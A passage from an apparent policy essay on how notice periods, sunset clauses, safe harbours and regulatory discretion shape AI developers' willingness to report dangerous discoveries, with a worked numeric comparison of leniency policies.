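Fixed review dates protect developers between reviews, but as British price caps showed, they also encourage companies to hold back improvements until the review has passed. Longer gaps between reviews make the protection worth more, but in AI, a rule that seems reasonable at one review may be out of date long before the next.

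A notice period before a new rule takes effect lowers the cost of disclosure while still allowing a stricter rule. Suppose a report leads to a duty costing $1 million a month, and the developer expects the government to replace the duty two years after announcing it. Six months' notice would cut the expected cost from $24 million to $18 million. The public would go without the safeguard during those six months, so a notice period suits paperwork and audits better than protection against an attack that could happen at any time.

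A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Adding one to a restriction reduces what a developer stands to lose and makes the promise to lift it more credible, because officials would have to act to break that promise. But a sunset clause weakens a safe harbour, because a developer that shares evidence wants protection for at least as long as officials can use it. Constantin reports that the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire in December 2026, just as the administration was trying to encourage more reports. Lawmakers could let restrictions expire while making the protection for past reports permanent.

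### The case for discretion

Every promise of leniency limits what officials can do when they learn something alarming. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now, gather information, and build the staff and legal powers to act if necessary. They think nobody can predict AI's development well enough to write detailed rules in advance.

They illustrate the danger of fixed rules with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature.

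Winter and Bullock regard reporting duties as a light burden. They say that under the Biden administration's proposed rule, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. But a developer may worry less about the effort of writing a report than about what the government will do after reading it. Winter and Bullock answer that an informed government can respond less harshly in an emergency than an ignorant one. If so, a developer might prefer to report a danger early, while officials still have time for a measured response.

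Some evidence supports them. When the government asked for comments on the proposed rule, none of the companies it would have covered objected to reporting in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports and stressed the need to keep the information secure. But a company that publicly opposed telling the government about dangers would have looked as if it had something to hide.

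Winter and Bullock also take seriously the objection that officials may abuse wider powers. They deliberately leave a large expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. That supervision may prevent some abuses, but a developer still has no assurance that its report will not lead to a stricter rule, because elected politicians may want that rule too.

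Regulators have options between full discretion and complete leniency. Suppose developers make 100 worrying discoveries in a year. Ninety-five are ordinary and would each lead to $10 million of harm, while five are severe and would each lead to $1 billion. Strict rules prevent all the harm from a reported discovery. Mild rules prevent $6 million of the harm if it is ordinary and $200 million if it is severe. Developers report 40 percent of their discoveries if officials can impose strict rules, and all of them if officials credibly promise mild rules.

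| Policy | Harm prevented, ordinary discoveries | Harm prevented, severe discoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | $380 million | $2,000 million | $2,380 million |
| Mild rules for everyone who reports | $570 million | $1,000 million | $1,570 million |
| Mild rules, except after severe discoveries | $570 million | $2,000 million | $2,570 million |

A promise of mild rules for everyone does worst here because it prevents officials from imposing stricter rules after the few severe discoveries, where they matter most. Developers would also have trouble believing the promise, since officials could prevent another $800 million of harm from each severe discovery by breaking it. A promise with an exception for severe discoveries does best and is easier to keep. The FAA and the EPA make similar exceptions for accidents and serious harm.

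A drawback of the exception is that a developer may not know how officials will classify its discovery. The advantage shrinks if some developers with ordinary discoveries stay silent to be safe, and it disappears if developers report fewer than two thirds of ordinary discoveries. A law could reduce the doubt by defining a severe discovery narrowly, but a narrow definition may exclude a danger that nobody foresaw. It could instead let an independent panel decide, but developers would have to trust the panel before showing it anything.
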